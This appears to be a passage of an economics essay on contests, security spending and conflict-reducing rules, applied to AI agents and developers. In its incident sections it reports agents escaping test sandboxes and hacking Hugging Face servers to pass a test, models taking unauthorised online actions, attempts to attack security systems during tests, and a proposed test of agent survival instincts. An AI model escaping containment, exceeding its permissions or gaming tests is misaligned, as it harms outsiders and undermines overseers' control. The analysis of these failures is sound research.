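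In other games, models come closer to the equilibrium than people do. In one, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is zero. According to Teo, people in one comparison guessed about 37 and recent models about 18. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* that models priced an asset near its underlying value in a trading experiment where people regularly create bubbles.

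The auction results are more mixed. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models in several auction formats in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. People usually bid more than that. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small model Llama-3-8B usually bid less, while Claude 3.5 Haiku bid too much. GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly the item's value.

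Sunk costs could help explain why people keep bidding in an escalating auction. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested whether mentioning a past investment made the open model gpt-oss-120B more likely to continue with a failing project. Mentioning one raises the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points in people, but it made practically no difference in the model under any of twelve conditions. However, the prompts stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so the model did not have to work out when to stop.

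### The missing human excess

Teo proposes a single explanation for these differences. He describes a person's choice as the sum of two parts:

human choice = classical prediction + human correction

The classical prediction is what standard theory prescribes for the game, often the Nash equilibrium. The correction is everything people add because they cannot do the full calculation, such as copying others or anchoring on a salient number. Teo argues that a language model can reproduce the solution to a well-known game from textbooks in its training data, so its correction should be close to zero. In a contest for 100, two language models would then each spend 25, while people would each spend 43 if they exceeded the equilibrium by 72 per cent, the median in Sheremeta's review.

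The idea gives a clear prediction for that contest, but some existing evidence doesn't fit it well. The equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is never to cooperate, so GPT-3.5's cooperation rate of 65 per cent is further from equilibrium than the human rate of 37 per cent. A model that cooperates this often might spend less than the equilibrium amount in a contest. All five models that Shah and colleagues tested also made a human mistake when bidding on common-value items, where the bidder who most overestimates the value tends to win and overpay. Like people, they made this mistake more severely in first-price auctions than in second-price ones.

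Teo also allows the classical prediction to change from game to game. It can be the Nash equilibrium, a model with limited steps of reasoning, or the quantal response equilibrium, which already includes random mistakes. Some human overspending would therefore count as a correction to the Nash equilibrium but as part of the quantal response prediction. A fair test has to fix the benchmark before anyone sees the results. The review behind the proposal is also limited because it draws largely on published abstracts, which rarely include the size of the differences.

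Knowing the theory of a game also doesn't guarantee playing it well. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran tournaments in which each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever made more trips to a state won it. This is a version of the Colonel Blotto game, which mathematicians have studied since 1921. People submitted more than 200 entries and took all of the top ten places against several popular language models. The models tended to submit simple, stereotyped divisions. Unspent trips were worthless, so the tournaments can't show whether models overspend, but they suggest that language models may fall back on rules of thumb when a contest has no single best choice.

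Teo expects models to show corrections of their own in unfamiliar games. This limits what his idea can predict for the eleven-unit game, because although the game's ratio formula is well known, its shrinking pie and bargaining stage are much less so.

### Testing agents on the eleven-unit game

The eleven-unit game would fill much of this gap, since it has a known equilibrium and human results for comparison. Each agent would receive its budget, choose how much to spend on protection, learn what its rival had spent and then make a demand. The prompt should tell the agent to maximise the units it can expect to end up with, and should avoid words such as "weapon" or "fair".

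One version should keep Clarke and Sopher's whole units for direct comparison with their students. Another should multiply every amount by 100, so each agent starts with 500 units and cooperation adds 100. This allows finer choices and stops a model from repeating an answer it may have read in the original paper. Researchers could then compare average spending with several possible rules. In the logit form, k becomes 0.01 to match the larger units.

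| How an agent might choose | Ratio formula | Logit form |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, selfish and risk-neutral | 275 | 450 |
| Two-thirds of its budget, as people did on average | 333 | 333 |
| Half of its budget | 250 | 250 |
| At random | 250 | 250 |
| Complete restraint | 0 | 0 |

An agent that spends 333 units under both formulas overspends by 58 under the ratio formula and underspends by 117 under the other, so testing only one formula could lead to the wrong conclusion. The spread of choices would distinguish random spending from a habit of spending half. Unequal budgets would also help, because a selfish agent with 700 units should still spend 275 under the ratio formula, while one that follows the two-thirds rule would spend 467.

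All protection spending in this game is wasteful, but under the ratio formula only spending above the equilibrium of 275 counts as overspending. At or below that level, an agent can still spend more than its best reply to what it expects its rival to spend. If it expects its rival to spend 100, its best reply is about 232, so spending 275 exceeds that by about 43 units. Researchers should ask for the agent's forecast in a separate copy of the conversation, because stating it might change the agent's choice.

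Several variations would help to identify the cause of any excess:

- Dividing the pie in proportion to protection, with no bargaining or random draw, removes the risk. If an agent still spends more than 275, caution about losing everything cannot be the reason.
- Giving the agent a table of payoffs removes the arithmetic. If the excess then disappears, it was probably a calculation error.
- Telling the agent that the loser will be shut down, in a game with no later rounds, tests for a survival bonus. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* cites work by Masumori and Ikegami from 2025 on a survival instinct in language-model agents. If spending in a fight rose from 275 to 325, the formula for the survival bonus would put its value at 200 units.

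The equilibrium depends on the conditions. With three agents and a total of 1,600 units, it rises to about 356 each, so higher spending in a larger group is not automatically overspending. Non-binding messages before a single round leave it at 275, and spending below that would be restraint. In a series with a known end and fresh budgets each round, selfish agents should spend 275 every time. If the end is unknown, lower spending can also be an equilibrium, because an agent can punish a rival that arms.

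Each condition needs several wordings and enough runs to measure the variation between them. Results should appear separately for each model, since an average of agents like GPT-5 and Sonnet would describe neither. A hundred runs of one model, unlike tests of a hundred people, show only how consistently that model behaves. Finding out whether the behaviour is common requires testing other models.

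## Whether AI developers spend too much or too little on security

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that build AI agents spend money to protect their model weights from theft and to try to stop their agents from breaking into other people's computers. Whether they spend too much depends on how one company's security affects everyone else. Companies will together spend too much if better security at one only diverts thieves to another, and too little if it also makes the others safer.

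### Security that moves the attack elsewhere

Suppose an attacker will strike one of two firms, and the victim loses L. The attacker prefers the weaker target but judges security imperfectly. If firm 1 spends x1 on security and firm 2 spends x2, let firm 1's chance of being the victim be x2 / (x1 + x2). Its chance of escaping is then x1 / (x1 + x2), which is the ratio formula again. Firm 1 wants to minimise

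cost to firm 1 = L · x2 / (x1 + x2) + x1

Avoiding a loss of L is worth as much to a firm as winning a prize of L, so the contest is the same as the basic one with L in place of V. Each firm therefore spends L/4.

With L at 100, each firm spends 25 and still has an even chance of losing 100. Its expected cost is 75, compared with 50 if neither firm bought security. The attack happens anyway, so the spending does not reduce the firms' combined loss from it. If the attacker chooses among four firms in the same way, their total spending rises to 75, as in the basic contest.

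Real attackers also care about what they can steal. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) assumes that an attacker picks the target with the highest expected value, which is the chance of success times the value of the prize. A bank with fairly good security may then be a more attractive target than a corner shop with none. Similarly, the company with the most valuable model would find it hard to divert a thief to another target.

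The result also assumes that the attacker never gives up. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a single defender sets its defences first, and an attacker then decides whether attacking is worth the cost. The defender can pay to discover weaknesses sooner or to repair breaches faster. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best to pay only for faster repair, which shortens a breach even if it can't prevent one. As attacks become more expensive, the defender also pays for discovery, then buys less of it once a smaller amount is enough to deter the attacker. Beyond a certain attack cost, the existing defences are enough to deter the attacker, so the defender buys nothing more. A security budget that is too small when attacks are cheap could therefore be wasted when they are expensive.

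### Breaches that spread

An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless airline. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) uses this example to study protection against risks that depend on what others do.

Suppose two firms can each pay c for protection. An unprotected firm has a probability p of a direct breach, which would cost it L, and a probability q of passing a breach to the other firm. Protection does not stop a breach passed on by the other firm. A firm can lose L only once.

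If the other firm is protected, protection saves pL, so it is worth buying when c is below pL. If the other firm is unprotected, a firm that pays for protection still expects to lose qL. Without protection it would expect to lose pL + (1 − p)qL. The difference is what protection is worth:

pL + (1 − p)qL − qL = p(1 − q)L

With p at 0.3, q at 0.2 and L at 100, protection is worth 30 to a firm if the other firm has it and only 24 if the other doesn't. It is worth less in the second case because the firm may suffer the loss anyway.

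For the two firms together, protection is worth more than either figure. If neither buys it, each expects to lose 30 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. If both buy it, each pays c and loses nothing. Comparing the totals gives:

| Cost of protection | What the firms do in equilibrium | What is best for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Below 24 | Both protect | Both protect |
| 24 to 30 | Both protect, or neither does | Both protect |
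| 30 to 44 | Neither protects | Both protect |
| Above 44 | Neither protects | Neither protects |

If protection costs 27, two firms that each expect the other not to buy it will both go without and lose 44 each, when they could have paid 27 each. If it costs 40, a firm won't buy protection even if it expects the other to, although both would be better off if both did.

Kunreuther and Heal found that a firm's incentive to protect itself can shrink towards zero as the number of unprotected firms rises. If each unprotected neighbour independently adds a 20 per cent risk, protection is worth about three times as much to a firm with four such neighbours as to a firm with nine. But good security can sustain itself once it is widespread. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* points out that when every airline checks baggage thoroughly, none has a reason to stop.

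In an earlier working paper, Kunreuther and Heal put computer security in the same class as airline security and theft protection in a different one. AI developers need both computer security and theft protection.

### Theft, sabotage and runaway agents

A single measure can push some attacks onto a rival and prevent others outright. Let L be a developer's own loss from a theft and H the harm to people outside the industry. Suppose that a fraction t of the risk a developer removes from itself reappears as risk to another developer, which would suffer the same loss. For each unit of risk it removes, the developer gains L. Everyone together gains (1 − t)(L + H). The developer therefore spends too little if

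H > tL / (1 − t)

If 60 per cent of the risk moves to a rival and L is 100, the developer spends too little when a theft would cause more than 150 in harm to outsiders, and too much when it would cause less. If no risk moves, the developer spends too little whenever a theft would harm outsiders at all. If all the risk moves, the spending is wasted however harmful the theft would be.

For stolen model weights, t depends on the thief. A criminal gang that wants any capable model can turn to the next company. A state that wants one company's best model has no good substitute, so security against states should move less of the risk. H may also be larger when the thief is a state. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack article, puts the leading AI companies at about the third level of a scale from the research organisation RAND. Security at that level is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders,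 but not states. The article also describes a reported incident in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. If the article's assessment is right, the companies are not protected against theft by states, which is where more security is most likely to be justified under the formula.

The threat of sabotage by a rival, by contrast, can lead a developer to spend too much on security. Suppose sabotage would destroy work worth 10 and also cost the leading developer a prize of 100. The leader would pay up to 110 to prevent this, but the two companies together would lose only 10, because the saboteur would win the prize. Most of the leader's security spending would protect its place in the race, as in the winner-take-all contests of earlier sections. Outsiders might still care who wins, for example if the saboteur were more reckless.

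A developer's own agents can also do damage if someone hijacks them or they exceed their instructions. Containing them does not make another company's agents more likely to escape, so t is close to zero. Many of the victims are outsiders, and the developer bears their losses only through lawsuits, regulation or damage to its reputation. The formula predicts too little spending most clearly in this case.

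A budget's name is a poor guide to the kind of protection it buys. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* defines security as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of the company's models, and treats alignment, the work of ensuring that models do not cause harm on their own, as a separate area. But engineers would also call an agent's isolated test environment security, even though it mostly protects outsiders.

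### Racing with less safety

A winner-take-all prize makes a developer more willing to spend on security that protects its lead, and less willing to spend on safety work that slows it down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the best-known model of the second effect.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

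Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety slightly, by an amount ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth s · e, because either AI works only with probability s. The team also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which it does one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when

s · e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e · n)

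If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Adding another team would lower each team's safety level to one third.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

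| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less hostility between teams lowers the risk in every row. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities raises it, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. Publishing capability scores could therefore make a race more dangerous, but keeping them secret would make it harder for the teams to trust each other.

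The two-economy model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, described earlier, gives a similar result. In the race model, each team chooses its safety level once and a failure ends the race, but real developers can also suffer smaller failures that delay them. A company that expects a breach to halt its training has a selfish reason to prevent one, so the race model probably overstates how far developers would cut safety measures that also prevent such delays.

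### AI on both sides of an attack

AI can help both attackers and defenders, and it need not help them equally. Bono models this as a contest between one defender and one attacker. The chance of a breach is

q = q0 · h / (q0 · h + (1 − q0)(1 + δ · d · s))

Here q0 is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, and h measures how much AI strengthens the attack. The amount of defensive AI is d, δ is how well each unit of it works, and s now measures how much useful information the defender has about threats. When the attacker invests in AI, h rises, and δ falls because the attacker learns to evade the particular defences it faces. Bono calls this fall in δ the adversarial discount.

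Suppose q0 is 20 per cent, the defender can deploy 3 units of AI, and s is 1. Attacking AI doubles h from 1 to 2 and halves δ from 1 to 0.5.

| | Defender has no AI | Defender uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has no AI | 20% | 6% |
| Attacker uses AI | 33% | 17% |

If the attacker's AI had made attacks stronger without weakening the defence, the last figure would be 11 per cent. The defender still gains a great deal from its own AI, since the chance of a breach would be 33 per cent without it. But each unit the defender deploys also gives the attacker's AI more to undermine. In Bono's model, some defensive spending therefore leads the attacker to invest more, until the defence is strong enough to discourage the attacker.

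Bono expects that a defender can only partly escape the discount by having its own AI attack its systems first. An attacker can adapt at once, whereas a defender has to fix each flaw it finds across all its systems without breaking anything else.

His main result concerns a defender with many systems to protect, such as email, cloud servers and employees' laptops. He divides how much one more unit of AI helps the attacker by how much it helps the defender, so a ratio below 1 favours the defender. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 for a single system, and the defender has a fixed number of analysts to cover ten. If the analysts handle each system's warnings separately, the ratio at the start of the arms race rises to 5. If every warning fully informs the defence of the other nine systems, the ratio stays at 0.5. If warnings are only half as informative for the other systems, the ratio is about 0.9,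 which still favours the defender. Sharing warnings between systems can therefore matter more than buying stronger defences for each one.

Companies could also share warnings with each other, but a company that shares a warning would receive only part of the benefit. Bono argues that companies will therefore share too little and spend too much on private defences that redirect attackers to other companies. He offers this as an economic argument and does not derive it from a model with several defenders. If an attacker has already corrupted a supplier's software, shared warnings can help detect what happens next but cannot undo the initial breach.

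A warning from one developer can help another find failures it had missed. In summer 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped during a test, Anthropic began an investigation that uncovered three incidents with its own models.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. Agents that were stuck on their tasks got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for a way to pass the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems.

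OpenAI's account supports the charge that it had spent too little on containing its agents. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it already monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring methods, so an older version might not have done as well.

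Some of the failure had little to do with money. An internal team noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of what the agents were doing. A larger budget would not necessarily have ensured that the warning reached them. Outside evidence on these missed signals is thin because OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

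Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which models reached real computer systems because an outside tester's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. The company concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, where it needed several. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions online.

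In early April, Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It also restricted access to systems that held model weights or customer data, and tightened the environments in which its software ran. But it acknowledges that this work did not cover tests of its models, especially tests run by other organisations. It usually reviewed only a sample of the records from those tests, after they had finished.

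OpenAI and Anthropic thus both had gaps where much of the harm would fall on outsiders, as the formula for H and t predicts. This is at most weak evidence for the formula, because both companies had deliberately switched off safeguards to measure what their models could do, which made these tests unusually dangerous, and a simple mistake would have left the same gap. According to Axios, Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, so the problem was not limited to one careless company.

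A breach alone does not prove that a company spent too little on security. Preventing every breach would cost more than the breaches do, so some will occur even at the efficient level of spending. Better evidence of underspending is that OpenAI had a relevant safeguard and had not applied it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it checks.

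An invented example shows how a developer can have too little incentive to monitor its tests. Suppose a test costs 100 to run, monitoring adds 20, and monitoring lowers the chance of a serious escape by 1 percentage point. If an escape would cost the developer 500 and outsiders 2,500, monitoring is worth 5 to the developer and 30 to everyone together. The developer would leave it out, even though its total benefit exceeds its cost. Nobody has published the real probabilities and losses, but when a network of agents can attack other companies, outsiders plausibly bear a large share of the loss.

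### What the companies did next

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put stronger barriers between its training systems and the internet. It also required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. If the monitoring system reports a likely serious violation and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI wrote that the new requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

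OpenAI also delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. The company ran this test itself and designed it around the July incident, so the results are weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

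Anthropic paused outside hacking tests and some of its riskier training. It built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, and asked outside testers to check that their environments were sealed. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

These delays are evidence against a simple reading of the race model, in which neither company would slow down alone. But they came after public failures, when the risk of another had become a commercial problem too. They also show that the companies now thought their previous level of protection was too low, though new information about their models could justify some of the increase even if the earlier level was not a mistake.

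Anthropic distinguishes its own decisions to put safety before speed from an industry-wide slowdown, which it says would need coordination and verification. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more sceptical. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he reads the company's stock-market filing as a refusal to slow frontier AI development on its own, and as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. If that reading is right, the company will accept some delays for security but still faces the pressure described in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

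### What spending figures would settle

The evidence suggests that, before July 2026, developers spent too little on containing agents. It does not show that they spend too little on security overall, because they may also spend too much on protecting their leads. If so, they could move money from protecting their leads to containing agents without increasing the total.

Published accounts rarely give enough detail to judge whether AI developers spend too much or too little on security. Epoch AI, a research organisation, divides Anthropic's estimated 2025 expenses of 9.7 billion dollars into 4.1 billion for research computing, 2.7 billion for serving customers, and 2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Its figures for the Chinese developers Minimax and Z.ai separate staff from other costs, but none of the three breakdowns lists security separately.

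Counting reassigned staff gives only a rough estimate of security spending. Assuming 150 engineers each cost 1 million dollars a year, three months of their work would cost about 38 million. That is about 0.4 per cent of the 8.95 billion dollars that The Indian Express reports Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The estimate leaves out permanent security staff and the computing power used for monitoring. It also leaves out the features Anthropic's product teams didn't build, which may have been a larger loss than the engineers' time.

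Even if an outsider knew that a company spent exactly 500 million dollars a year on security, they could not judge whether that was too much without also knowing how far it reduced the risk of a breach, how much of that risk moved to other companies, and how much harm a breach would do to the public. Comparing that spending with the equilibrium level would require knowing the company's own expected losses and its beliefs about its rivals' spending. A budget divided by purpose would at least show how much went to protecting trade secrets and how much to containing agents.

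### State spending on defence AI

Governments face similar incentives when they buy AI for defence. One state's AI weapons mostly cancel out its rival's, so each state may be choosing its best response to the other while both spend more than is good for them together. If AI also makes luck matter less in battle, it raises decisiveness, which the production-or-protection model predicts will increase waste.

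AI that finds flaws in widely used software can protect everyone who uses that software. A state that reports a flaw makes itself, its allies and its rivals safer, while a state that keeps the flaw secret can use it in an attack. Each state therefore has reason to spend too much on finding flaws to exploit and too little on getting them fixed. Total military budgets do not show how much states spend on each.

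## Rules that reduce the spending

Two parties that already spend the equilibrium amount will spend less only under different rules. Adding a rule to the eleven-unit game gives an estimate of how much that rule would save. The figures for that game are calculated from the model for two equal, selfish and risk-neutral parties, unless an experiment is named.

### Leaving the loser a share

Suppose a court or platform gives the winner a share s of the pie and the loser the rest. Each party is then sure of 1 − s and competes only for the difference between the two shares, which is 2s − 1:

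payoff of party 1 = ((1 − s) + (2s − 1) · p1) · (R − x1 − x2)

When both parties spend x, one more unit of protection raises p1 by 1/(4x) and costs party 1 half a unit of pie. Party 1 stops where these balance:

(2s − 1) · (R − 2x) / (4x) = 1/2

Solving for x gives

x = (2s − 1)R / (4s)

| Winner's share | Each spends | Each expects | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.75 | 2.75 | 50% |
| 90% | 2.44 | 3.06 | 44% |
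| 75% | 1.83 | 3.67 | 33% |
| 60% | 0.92 | 4.58 | 17% |
| 50% | 0 | 5.50 | 0% |

Guaranteeing the loser a quarter of the pie reduces spending on protection as much as the prospect of a fight that would destroy half the pie, but without risking any of it. The rule works only if someone can stop the winner from taking the loser's share. It could also discourage production in a more realistic game. The players here can use their units only for production or protection, but if they could keep some for themselves, each would get back only half of what it put into the pie under an even split. Dividing the pie in proportion to contributions would fix this, if someone could measure them.

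The guaranteed share must not depend on protection spending, because dividing the pie in proportion to spending leaves the equilibrium at 2.75.

### Proportional prizes and default options

*Overbidding in Contests* (Sylwestrzak, 2025) compared proportional and winner-take-all prizes in an online experiment with 222 people. Groups of three competed against the same rival group for 20 rounds. Each player received 1,000 tokens per round and chose how many to spend on the contest. Under the winner-take-all rule, the prize was worth 1,000 tokens to each member of the winning group, while under the proportional rule the two groups shared the prize and each member received a proportion of that amount. In half of the versions, the box where players typed their choice already contained the number 1, which they could accept or replace.

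| Prize | Default of 1 token | Average spending per group | Choices to spend all 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | No | 1,371 | 7% |
| Winner takes all | Yes | 1,681 | 23% |
| Proportional | No | 1,466 | 17% |
| Proportional | Yes | 1,176 | 13% |

Equilibrium spending is 250 tokens per group if members care only about their own earnings, and 750 if each group acts as a single player. All four averages are far higher than either figure. Sharing the prize in proportion to spending did not reduce spending by itself.

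The low default reduced spending by 20 per cent when the groups shared the prize, but spending was 23 per cent higher with the default when one group took everything. Sylwestrzak suggests that the default gave players a low reference point when they shared the prize, but provoked them to outdo it when one group took everything. This is speculative, since players chose exactly 1 token in only 8 and 4 per cent of decisions. Each version also had only 8 to 11 separate pairs of groups, so a few high-spending pairs could account for much of the difference.

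Developers can easily try defaults with AI agents by writing them into the software. But an owner who wants their agent to win can change the default. The result for winner-take-all prizes is also a reason to test a default before adopting it.

### Caps

A cap limits what each party may spend. With a cap of 1 unit, both parties in the eleven-unit game spend 1, since each would like to spend more. That leaves 9 units, of which each expects 4.5. A cap can also stop spending caused by mistakes or spite, which better incentives may not prevent.

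A lower cap saves more but makes cheating more tempting. The table gives the best secret violation in the whole-number game.

| Cap | Each expects if both comply | Cheat spends | Cheat expects | Honest party expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.50 | 1 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 2 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3 | 3.60 | 2.40 |
| None | 2.50 | – | – | – |

If an inspector catches half of all violations, a fine deters cheating when it is more than twice the gain. The fine must therefore exceed 0.2 units for a cap of 2, about 1.7 for a cap of 1, and 9 for a complete ban. A party starts with only 5 units, so it couldn't pay the fine needed to enforce a ban. A fine of 5 would be enough only if the inspector caught more than 90% of violations of the ban.

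Parties can also obey a cap but evade its purpose by buying something else. A firm with a limit on lawyers, for example, can hire lobbyists. Suppose each party has used its 1 capped unit and can buy another kind of protection that works half as well. Each then buys 1.25 units of the substitute, which brings its total spending to 2.25 and its expected payoff to 3.25. The cap still helps, but the substitute removes more than half of its benefit. Neither party would buy the substitute only if it were less than about 22 per cent as effective as the capped kind.

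A cap on protection can do harm when there are outside attackers. Suppose 3 units of protection each would keep thieves away, but the capped level of 1 unit each would not. The cap raises the pie from 5 units to 9, but the parties are worse off if thieves then take more than 4 of those 9 units, or 44 per cent. Exempting defence against outsiders avoids this only if the inspector can distinguish it from protection that also helps in the dispute. For example, an agent could use the same software to scan incoming messages for fraud and to collect evidence against its partner.

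### Paying a rival not to fight

One party can pay the other to give up its claim. In the eleven-unit game, a rival that expects 2.75 from the usual contest should accept that amount to stay unarmed, leaving the payer 8.25. But the payment must come before either side buys protection, and the rival must be unable to take the money and arm anyway.

*Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) reports an experiment in which 104 students competed in pairs for a prize of 60, with a new opponent in each of 30 rounds. In two of the three versions, one player could offer the other money before they competed. If the recipient accepted a binding offer, the player who made it got the whole prize. If the offer was non-binding, the recipient could keep the money and still fight. Theory predicts that players will offer 15 when offers bind and nothing when they don't.

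| Version | Fights avoided | Spending by each player in a fight | Pair's average earnings | Predicted earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0% | 29.3 | 1.4 | 30 |
| Binding payments | 68% | 26.5 | 42.8 | 60 |
| Non-binding payments | 14% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 30 |

Without payments, pairs wasted almost the entire prize. Binding payments saved most of it, although recipients rejected about a third of offers. The rejected offers averaged 23.3, while players in that version earned only about 3.5 from a fight. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that the players who rejected offers may have enjoyed winning or resented an unequal division.

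Non-binding payments helped too, although in theory they should have changed nothing. Players made a positive offer about two-thirds of the time. Only 39 per cent of the improvement came from avoiding fights, and the rest came from spending less in the fights that still happened. Players who made larger offers spent less in a later fight. Their offers may have signalled goodwill, or they may have had a fixed budget for both offers and fighting.

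People outside the laboratory also pay without a contract. Kimbrough and Sheremeta cite a survey in which 42 per cent of rural Paraguayan households said they gave gifts to potential thieves to deter theft.

*Why can't we be friends?* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2014) reports a later experiment with non-binding payments. Pairs were 44 per cent more likely to avoid conflict when players had earned their roles than when they had received them at random. But players whose offers failed to prevent a fight spent more out of spite, which offset the benefit.

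In all of these experiments, players negotiated before spending anything on the contest. Kimbrough and Sheremeta warn that the results may change if the parties arm first, as they do in the eleven-unit game. A payment made after they arm can prevent a fight but can't recover the money already spent. If rivals know that payments are coming, they may arm more heavily so they can demand larger ones.

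A payment that benefits both parties can also hurt everyone else. When a drug's patent expires, its maker may pay a competitor to delay a cheaper version, and patients pay more as a result. Agents that pay each other not to compete for customers would raise the same problem.

### Tossing a coin

When a prize is hard to divide, such as a single contract, the parties can agree to toss a coin for it and avoid spending on a contest. The stronger party will agree only if it expects at least as much from the toss as from the contest. In the ratio contest, it will accept a fair coin only if its effort is at most about 2.4 times as effective as its rival's.

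Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, tested this with 180 students who competed in pairs for a prize of 100. If both members of a pair chose to flip a coin instead of fighting, the result was binding. The stronger player's effort counted either 1.5 or 4 times as much as the weaker player's. At 1.5 times, the stronger player can expect 36 from a fight and should prefer the coin flip, which is worth 50 on average. At 4 times, the stronger player can expect 64 and should fight.

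| Difference in strength | Predicted fights | Actual fights | Pair's earnings without the coin | Pair's earnings with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 0% | 40% | 44.9 | 75.8 |
| 4 to 1 | 100% | 63% | 54.8 | 76.1 |

Fights were more common between very unequal players, as predicted, but the coin helped both groups. Weaker players almost always chose it. The stronger player would lose only 14 on average by making the wrong choice in either case.

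A biased coin could have made both players better off even when one was four times as strong as the other. The weaker player expects only 4 from a fight, so both should accept any coin that gives the stronger player between a 64 and a 96 per cent chance of winning. They would still have to agree on which coin in that range to use, and on how strong each player is.

A coin toss is less reliable when the loser can ignore the result. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013), 198 people played 30 rounds for a prize of 100, always with the same partner of equal strength. Anyone who lost the toss could reject the result and fight. In theory, the loser always fights, because fighting is worth 25 and accepting is worth nothing.

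| Coin toss | Rounds with a toss | Losers who accepted the result | Fights avoided | Average earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic and free | 100% | 58% | 54% | 37.0 |
| Optional and free | 71% | 61% | 41% | 35.5 |
| Optional, costing each player 5 | 26% | 78% | 20% | 33.5 |

Most losers kept the agreement, and those who had paid for the toss were the most likely to. Kimbrough and colleagues think the fee discouraged players who did not intend to accept a loss, and that paying it signalled a willingness to cooperate. But the fee also discouraged so many pairs from using the toss that fighting was more common overall.

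A fee of 5 would not deter a selfish agent that expected to meet its partner only once. If the partner always accepts the result, an agent that fights whenever it loses the toss can expect 57.5 after the fee, compared with 45 if it accepts every result. Knowing that they would meet again was therefore probably a major reason the players accepted the result so often.

### Applying the rules to AI agents

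Software could make some of these agreements easier to enforce by acting as an escrow service, which holds money for two parties and releases it once they have met agreed conditions. The agents' owners could each deposit money that they would lose if an inspector caught their agent breaking a cap. Each deposit would have to be at least as large as the fine calculated for that cap. With a cap of 1 unit and a one in two chance of detection, this is about 1.7 units. Paying a forfeited deposit to the honest party would also compensate it for the violation, from which it loses about 1.8 units.

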